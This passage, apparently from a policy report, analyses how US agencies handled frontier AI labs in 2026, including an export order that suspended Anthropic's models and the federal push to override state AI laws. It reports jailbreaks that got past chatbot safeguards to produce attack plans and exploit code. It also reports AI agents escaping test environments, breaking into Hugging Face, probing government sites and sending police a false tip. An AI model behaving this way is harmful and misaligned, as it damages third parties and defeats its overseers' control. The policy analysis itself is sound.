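The companies have promoted independent evaluation firms, but they can limit what those firms see or stop using them. Members of Congress asked in August why CAISI had stopped publishing, and they can hold hearings. But CAISI's duties are not written into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so an administration can change them without a vote. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes results without evidence that others can verify.

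GAO, Congress's auditor, provided a rare outside check in November. In the spring its staff had posed as ordinary users and asked the public versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks. Each service at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account. But GAO's staff got around the safeguards every time, and within 12 hours they had plans that outside experts judged workable, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

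Two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had been under testing agreements with the government since 2024, but the agreements had not made their products secure against a determined user. GAO ran only one test on each model, too few to rank the companies. It could test the models only after their public release, and it cannot make a lab fix them.

### When an agency assesses models that it uses

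The NSA director decides which models the June order covers, and the agency has its own interest in the models it assesses. It spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, and it had reportedly begun using Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

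An agency that wants new hacking tools has a reason to cover many models, because the framework lets the government see a covered model before other users do. Its interest in those tools therefore doesn't necessarily make it lenient about which models to cover. The conflict is more serious once testing begins. Suppose testers find that a model can break into a widely used type of router. The public would be safer if the lab restricted that ability before release and the manufacturer fixed the router. An agency that spies through such routers might prefer to keep both the ability and the flaw secret. It might also exaggerate the danger so that its rivals get the model later. Outsiders could not tell what motivated the agency, because the tests are classified.

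The order includes some protection against this. Before deciding what counts as a covered model, the NSA director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and distribute fixes. But the director does not have to consult the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, about which models are covered, although the order gives the department a consulting role in designing the overall process.

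The NSA is worth involving because its staff know how real attacks work and can judge how much a model would help an attacker. Some officials wanted to route all testing through the agency, according to Gold. Others replied that only CAISI had the right staff for the work and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate it. One option would be for NSA experts to help run the tests while a civilian office that doesn't use the models for spying decides how to act on the results.

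The Super Intelligence Force has a similar conflict. Besides Clayton, it includes Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic and announced the Pentagon's eight new suppliers. He will help recommend how the government should regulate companies whose products he wants the military to adopt. Andrew Ferguson, one of the vice chairs, runs the FTC and can represent consumers. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a matter of national security, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

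### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a similar conflict for 20 years. Congress created it in 1946, and it took over the nuclear weapons program. In 1954 Congress also told it to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants and to regulate their safety. The AEC put its safety staff under a separate director in 1961, but he and the officials promoting nuclear power reported to the same commissioners.

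A dispute over emergency cooling showed the strengths and weaknesses of this arrangement. If a pipe broke and a reactor lost its cooling water, an emergency system was supposed to flood the core before it melted. In small-scale tests for the AEC in Idaho in late 1970, most of the emergency water escaped through the break instead of reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the calculations behind reactor licenses, though they did not prove that a full-size system would fail. The AEC issued interim safety criteria in 1971. Critics thought them too weak and forced public hearings, which ran from January 1972 to the summer of 1973. Experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they had doubts about the criteria too.

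The final rule lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal cladding around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. As the leverage view predicts, an agency with its own laboratories and close ties to industry had found a problem and eventually wrote a stricter rule. But it took public hearings, in which outsiders could question the agency's experts, to get from the problem to the rule.

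Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, giving safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research, promotion and weapons to another agency. But after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulators.

No company could run a commercial reactor without a license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and the NSA has no such power over AI labs. Bias at the AEC could therefore do more damage, but critics could also challenge its licensing decisions by intervening in a case, demanding documents and appealing to a court. Executive Order 14409 doesn't require labs to get a license, so outsiders have no such proceeding to join. The order also creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government.

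## How Washington responded when models proved dangerous in 2026

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, created no licensing requirement for new AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

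Between July and September, the public learned of a different danger: AI agents had entered other organizations' computer systems. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code, and had probed US government websites. Federal officials responded with subpoenas, a Senate hearing and a task force. As of the end of November, there were no reports that the federal government had ordered OpenAI to withdraw or withhold a model because of these incidents.

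OpenAI was expanding its military work during these months, while Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon. The dependence view predicts this difference in treatment. But the labs also differed in political standing, in the danger their models posed, and perhaps in how they dealt with officials.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against that use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend their systems.

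Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

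Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and took effect immediately. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The license requirement covered foreign nationals both in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for Americans too, but it kept its older models available.

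Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company argued that perfect jailbreak resistance is probably impossible, so recalling models for flaws this small would stop every lab from releasing anything. It later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration attack.

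Officials thought the flaw was much more serious. They told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more powerful model's full cyber abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, attributed the government's assessment to CAISI, but the White House had already restricted what CAISI could publish.

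Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of models for cyber, biological and other dangers. The company wanted Congress to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

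Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license because its product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

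To use these provisions, the Commerce Department had to treat the model as something the export rules cover. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before controlled a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code.

It also had to treat access to the model as an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, text travels to Canada but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate remote use, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

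The export rules also treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt probably doesn't release either, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or code.

The department's best reply is probably that users can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing inside it. In distillation, a rival lab sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this. But the rules on release to foreigners inside the country exempt software in the form that computers run, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard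 to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

The order was also very broad. The regulation concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries, but the order's license requirement applied worldwide, even to a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it saw no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he called the legal authority plausible, though he found the facts unclear.

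On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the technical evidence and whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard. They also asked whether the department had skipped an interagency and public notice process that the statute requires, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. On June 23, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

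Kessler told a House hearing in July that no interagency review took place because an "is informed" letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review license applications. He declined to confirm Jassy's role and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

The Pentagon therefore had no formal say in the order and little reason to object, since it was already trying to remove Anthropic from its systems. The order shows that Washington will act quickly and forcefully against a frontier lab, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if the Pentagon wanted to protect one.

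### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick eased the order on June 26, letting organizations on a trusted list use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Anthropic described the organizations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure, and Reddie reports that the change also gave government agencies access.

The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That looks like the Air Force's waivers for Boeing. But it also fits the stated concern about misuse, because a vetted electricity company is less likely than an anonymous user to use the model to attack someone else's network.

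The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which the company says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick banned the model, as well as the new ones, and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

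Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also offered the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. Bove called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

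The leverage view expects a government to win safety concessions like these as a customer, but Lutnick won them with export controls. The warning had also come from a private company, not from officials who had learned about the model by using it.

### The request to OpenAI

In the last week of June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of approved partners at first. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). Lutnick, who discussed it with Altman that week, wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested the model. Axios described the request as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release.

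OpenAI agreed and announced the limited release on June 26, the same day Lutnick eased the order against Anthropic. The wider release followed on July 9. Altman complained publicly that the process "isn't quite" what the company considered optimal, but he did not challenge it.

The public therefore waited 13 days longer than OpenAI's partners for GPT-5.6, while Fable 5 was offline for about two and a half weeks. Anthropic's delay was more damaging because customers had already begun building Fable 5 into their products, whereas OpenAI's customers had nothing to remove. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised Anthropic's customers to trace every internal tool that might still call the model.

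OpenAI also received no written threat of prosecution, though it had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary process.

OpenAI's work for the Pentagon did not exempt it from the delay. But the military still had the model it was already using, so the delay did not deprive officials of anything they depended on.

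### Agents that left their test environments

The agent incidents showed that a model can be dangerous before its release. To evaluate an agent, a lab has to let it act, usually inside a closed environment, and the agent may find a way out. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes later escapes by OpenAI's agents, including some in which they hacked government websites. Anthropic's models had also tried to access government sites, and one had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

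Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry with a letter to Altman on September 9. He wrote that more than 1,200 agents had escaped and about 700 had reached Hugging Face's internal systems, according to The Blaze's *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (2026). *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley asked 16 questions, gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer, and called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behavior. Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate queries (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

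Hawley then chaired a hearing on September 30. He argued that AI developers should pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said agents now do too much work, too quickly, for people to supervise closely, so companies use AI to monitor other AI systems. He asked for more public reporting of incidents. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the senators did not agree on what to do next and that Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

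The Federal Trade Commission went further, confirming on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* dates the commission's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic to October 14. Each was more than 50 pages long and requested documents about the security incidents, as well as privacy policies and marketing materials. The commission polices deceptive claims, so it could have a case if a lab told customers that its systems were secure while its agents were escaping.

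A subpoena forces a company to hand over documents, but it doesn't change how the company tests its agents. A successful case would probably end in a payment or a supervised security program, and the military could keep using the company's models under either. The commission's willingness to investigate OpenAI is therefore only weak evidence against the view that governments are less willing to regulate labs they depend on for defense.

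State officials also acted. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around October 1, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Engadget reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws. California does not rely on OpenAI for defense, and its subpoena came about two weeks before the federal ones. But Bonta is a Democrat with a long record of opposing the administration on AI, so his speed is weak evidence about the effect of military dependence.

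It is harder to find out whether the Pentagon, as a customer, responded to the incidents. News accounts of the federal inquiries do not mention any change to OpenAI's military contracts, but the parties could have amended them in private.

### A duty to report, without a penalty

In October, Trump's Super Intelligence Force took the step closest to a binding order. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. Gold (2026) writes in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that this incident prompted the task force's first "action".

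The task force announced that labs must report such incidents and fix them as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how officials would check compliance or what would happen to a company that didn't report an incident.

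The task force's charter also listed a legal duty to report only as a topic for study, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A lab that ignored the announcement might anger the White House but would not clearly break any law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the effort lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress.

The task force's head, Jay Clayton, said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk. He also rejected the excuse that an autonomous agent acted on its own and said the developer is responsible for what its product does.

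The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate AI investigations, recommend enforcement priorities and advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Its founding memorandum emphasizes misuse of AI by foreign governments, criminal organizations and companies that break the law, and does not create new safety duties for developers.

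These bodies could make it easier for the Pentagon to lobby other agencies. The new task force has asked prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation or seek charges. It is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Hegseth, Emil Michael and the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. The Pentagon had to object to the Qualcomm case in open court, but it could now raise such concerns privately with Ferguson. There is no public evidence that it has.

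### Dependence, favor, severity or cooperation

The federal responses to the two labs can be set side by side.

| Danger | Lab | Federal response | Effect on the lab's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of Fable 5 | Anthropic | License requirement with criminal and civil penalties | Both models offline, Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks |
| Cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Request to limit the release | Public release 13 days after partners |
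| Agents in outside systems, including Hugging Face | OpenAI | FTC subpoena, Senate inquiry | No reported order to withdraw a model |
| Agents on government websites | Anthropic | FTC subpoena, instruction to fix the problem | No reported order to withdraw a model |

Fear of losing a capability could hardly have influenced the June order, even though military dependence would explain why Anthropic, which the Pentagon was replacing, got the harshest treatment. The two models were three days old, and users could go back to the ones they had relied on the week before, so in the terms of the earlier worked example, the replacement time was close to zero. An order making OpenAI stop testing some of its agents wouldn't have taken a working model away from the military either, though it could have delayed the next one.

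The later incidents also fit this explanation poorly. If OpenAI escaped an order because the Pentagon needed it, Anthropic should have been treated more harshly when its own agents reached government websites. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission sent both labs subpoenas of similar length. But Anthropic's known incidents were milder than the Hugging Face break-in, so officials may still have judged Anthropic more strictly.

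Political favor fits the June order better. Anthropic was suing the administration, and Judge Lin later found that officials had already punished it illegally for its speech. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, but the government left GPT-5.5 on the market. But less than two weeks after the order, officials asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, and a few days later they restored Anthropic's models. If they had mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic, they could have kept its models offline for much longer.

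Severity may explain the difference, depending on how one measures it. The agents did more damage, since they broke into a real company, while the Amazon researchers only demonstrated what someone might do. But Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and a serious jailbreak could have helped many attackers at once. On the day the department lifted the controls, the CIA's director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Officials who saw the technology that way might act before learning how serious a flaw was.

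After the order, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of how to grade jailbreaks, since it has just lost two products over one. Still, the government has not published a scale of its own that would show why it acted against Fable 5 and left similar models alone.

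Accounts of Anthropic's cooperation conflict. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the government's concerns seriously and had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said officials at first gave no details and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Anthropic had also spent weeks before the release testing the model's safeguards with the government. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials since before the order against Anthropic, and nobody has reported a similar dispute.

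The law may have mattered as well. Export controls restrict who receives a technology, so Lutnick could at least argue that they covered foreign users of Fable 5. They are poorly suited to a case where an American lab's agents escape during its own tests, because the danger doesn't come from giving a foreigner access. Officials may have issued no order after the Hugging Face incident partly because no statute obviously authorized one. But they had already stretched export controls in June, and could perhaps have done the same with another law in August.

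### Why two cases can't separate the causes

A fair test of whether dependence made the government lenient would compare two labs that broke the same rule in the same way and differed only in how much the military needed them. The June order and the Hugging Face incident differ in almost every respect. The June order involved a lab in dispute with the Pentagon, a released product, possible misuse by outsiders and an argument about cooperation. The Hugging Face incident involved a growing military supplier, an accident in testing and a break-in that had already happened.

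Suppose we could score the federal response and found it 10 points harsher toward Anthropic than toward OpenAI. Political hostility might account for all 10 points. A lack of cooperation might account for 6 and the number of users at risk for 4. Or dependence might account for 15, minus 5 for the greater damage done by OpenAI's agents. Each combination adds up to 10, so we couldn't tell from these two cases which one is right.

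Comparing the two responses to Anthropic helps a little. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk before both the June order and the October subpoenas, but only the June order took its models away. Its standing with the Pentagon therefore can't fully explain the difference. Either the kind of danger also mattered, or something else had changed by October. By then, Anthropic had promised to cooperate more closely, the White House had persuaded the main labs to sign its accord, and the D.C. Circuit had upheld the designation.

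Government records could settle more than another comparison of outcomes could. Messages between Anthropic and the White House on June 12 would show whether the company refused to fix the flaw, and CAISI's assessment would show how dangerous officials believed the flaw was. Correspondence between the Pentagon and the agencies investigating OpenAI would be the most direct evidence on whether dependence on a supplier weakens regulation. Democrats will be able to subpoena such records when they take control of both chambers of Congress on January 3, 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

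## The federal effort to override state AI laws

The government's responses to Anthropic and OpenAI are hard to compare because the two labs did different things. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, avoids this problem because it would free every developer from the same state rules, including labs that sell nothing to the Pentagon and one that is suing the Pentagon. Favoritism toward a single lab therefore can't explain much of the administration's support for preemption.

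Since 2025, supporters of preemption have pursued it through a budget bill, a defense bill, an executive order and a series of drafts in Congress. They made much of their case in public, so if the military's need for the labs were an important motive, we would expect at least some of them to have mentioned it.

### The attempts so far

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the moratorium's proponents warned of losing the AI race to China without it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

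Supporters then tried to add their proposal to the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, but Congress passed the act without it. Legislators often attach stalled measures to the annual defense bill, so the attempt to use it here is poor evidence that the military wanted preemption.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in other ways. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives these instructions:

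- The attorney general sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The commerce secretary identifies "onerous" state laws. States that have them lose access to part of the money left in a federal broadband program.
- Other agencies consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
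- The Federal Trade Commission explains when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make a model alter its "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The advisers' bill had to exempt some state laws, including those on child safety and on a state's own purchases of AI, but these exemptions don't limit the lawsuits. Under such a bill, California could require a safety test of a lab that wanted to sell it a chatbot, but might not be able to require the same test of other labs.

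The instruction to the trade commission arose from a dispute over discrimination. Trump's example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force a model to give false results so that it treated groups alike. On this theory, a developer that obeyed the state would be deceiving its customers. The theory has little to do with laws requiring labs to publish safety plans, but Trump also told the commerce secretary to look for state laws that compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment. A challenge on that ground could extend to safety laws.

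By late November 2026 these efforts had not produced a court ruling against a state AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) puts the closest thing to a federal victory in Colorado, where both the Justice Department and xAI had sued. In May, before any court ruled, the state replaced its law with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. The Federal Trade Commission voted in July to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

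Congress has been moving toward a narrower bill. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On July 23 they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would also bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

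On November 19 Trahan proposed turning that ban into "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. If the federal law gave a lab seven days to report an incident, a state could keep a three-day deadline but not a 15-day one. The comparison would be harder if a state required faster reports about fewer kinds of incident, because someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

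Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, so the version that preserves stricter state laws has better prospects than it did in July.

### The reasons supporters gave

The table compares four prominent arguments for preemption. Google and OpenAI made theirs in March 2025, in response to a White House request for advice on its AI Action Plan. Just Security described preemption as a common theme of the submissions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a trade group for technology companies.

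| Supporter | National security | Foreign rivals | Growth and innovation | Differing state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | State laws may "undermine our national security" | China wants to overtake America by 2030 | State rules could slow innovation | 781 proposed bills |
| Google, March 2025 | One national framework would protect it | "Global AI competition" | A national framework would help innovation | Wants one framework |
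| Trump's order, December 2025 | One general mention | A race with unnamed "adversaries" | Companies need freedom from "cumbersome regulation" | 50 sets of rules |
| CCIA, 2025–2026 | None reported | American leadership in AI | About $600 billion in federal savings | Its main complaint |

All four cite growth and the problem of differing laws, and three mention national security, but nobody in the table names a military system that a state law would interrupt. OpenAI and Google treat security as a matter of which country leads in AI, much as Ellen Lord did with 5G in the Qualcomm case.

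The cost argument comes with the most numbers. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. OpenAI's figure of 781 also counts proposals, and most proposals fail. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. If preemption did not speed up adoption, the estimate would fall to about $39 billion.

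Companies do face some conflicts between state laws. At a panel on December 1, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, described rules that require a website to check users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also worried that small businesses would withdraw from states where compliance cost too much. Those are good reasons for a common standard on age checks, but weaker reasons to override safety laws for frontier labs, which are few and rich and, so far, face similar demands from the states that have legislated.

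### OpenAI's offer in March 2025

OpenAI linked defense work to relief from state law more openly than the other supporters did. Lehane (2025), who runs the company's global affairs, proposed that labs cooperate with the federal government voluntarily and receive protection from state rules in return. The Pentagon had not yet awarded its four contracts.

The Commerce Department would run the program, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. The main terms were:

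| What the government would get | What a participating lab would get |
|---|---|
| Information about new risks and capabilities | Exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models |
| A place to test models on secure federal premises | Other protection from liability |
| Help in developing technical standards | Classified intelligence about threats to its models |
| A clearer comparison of American and foreign models | Easier routes to government contracts, including national security projects |

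Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress. He cited SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024, as an example of the rules he wanted to override.

The government would have gained access to the labs, which is valuable on the leverage view, but given up binding rules in exchange. Because the exemption was for participating companies, a lab that stopped cooperating might have come back under state law, which would have given labs a reason to stay in the program. But the state rules would then have been useful mainly as a threat, and anyone harmed by a cooperating lab would have had less protection.

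Lehane's security argument was that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so an American lab pays for compliance while its rival in Hangzhou may not. Fortune (2025) noted how often the submission mentioned China and the threat from its AI industry. The argument is sound, but its importance depends on the cost of complying. Publishing a safety plan costs a large lab very little compared with training a model. A law that delayed every release by six months would matter much more, and Lehane didn't estimate the cost of either.

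In the submission, OpenAI was trying to become a supplier that the military would need, which doesn't fit the claim that officials feared losing a product they relied on. Lehane complained that national security staff were "largely unable to harness the benefits" of AI. He wanted officials to shorten cloud security approvals, which took 12 to 18 months, and to speed up facility clearances, which could take a year or more. He also asked the government to pay for custom models for tasks such as geospatial intelligence and classified nuclear work.

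That is closer to Stigler's theory, in which a company seeks favorable rules from government, than to fear of losing a capability. But the plan could have created that fear later. It would have brought models into classified systems while removing some of the state rules that applied to their makers, so a future regulator would have faced a supplier that was harder to replace.

The administration went on to do much of what Lehane proposed, though he may not have caused it. CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements, and the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract. Congress has not passed the preemption of state AI laws that he also proposed.

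### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

OpenAI's position changed as its military business grew. In an earlier letter to Newsom, it asked him to align California's rules with federal and global guidelines, and compared state regulation of AI to rules that might have held back transistor makers during the Space Race. In June 2026, its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework that would build on the states' frontier safety laws and strengthen CAISI.

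In August, OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53, the state's new safety law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on September 9, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. He wrote that OpenAI will keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts.

His proposal includes common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a lab must complete before deploying a model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The same week, OpenAI backed four California bills. They covered independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and screening against biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national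 regulation*.

The dependence view does not easily explain why the government held back even though OpenAI asked for regulation. If officials were afraid of damaging an important supplier, the supplier's own request should have reassured them. Yet the White House relied on a voluntary accord that month, and Congress passed no safety law. Either officials were worried about other suppliers or they had different reasons for holding back.

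OpenAI also had several reasons to change its mind. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that the company was preparing to go public, and Lehane argued that AI systems that speed up AI research require more than voluntary commitments. By then some states had passed safety laws, so there would be rules even if Congress did not act. A national law might still give OpenAI the single set of rules it had wanted in 2025.

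Regulation can also hurt a company's competitors. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI may want stronger rules in California only partly to prevent a catastrophe. If an outside audit cost $5 million (an invented figure), OpenAI would earn that in about an hour at its third-quarter rate, while a startup might have to delay a release to pay for it. Stigler would have expected a large company to support such a rule. Revenue thresholds reduce this problem by exempting small developers, but they also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model.

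### Fear of a rival power

Abiri thinks the main force behind deregulation is the argument, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," that a country must first win the AI race and can deal with safety afterward. Senator Ted Cruz made this argument in 2025 when he said America would beat China by innovating faster, not by copying European rules. Members of both parties accept some version of it, although Democrats more often say good rules can help the country stay ahead.

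Abiri argues that this policy makes sense only if a lead gained by moving fast lasts, regulation slows developers substantially, and racing without safeguards makes the country safer. He thinks all three assumptions are false. Against the first, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months.

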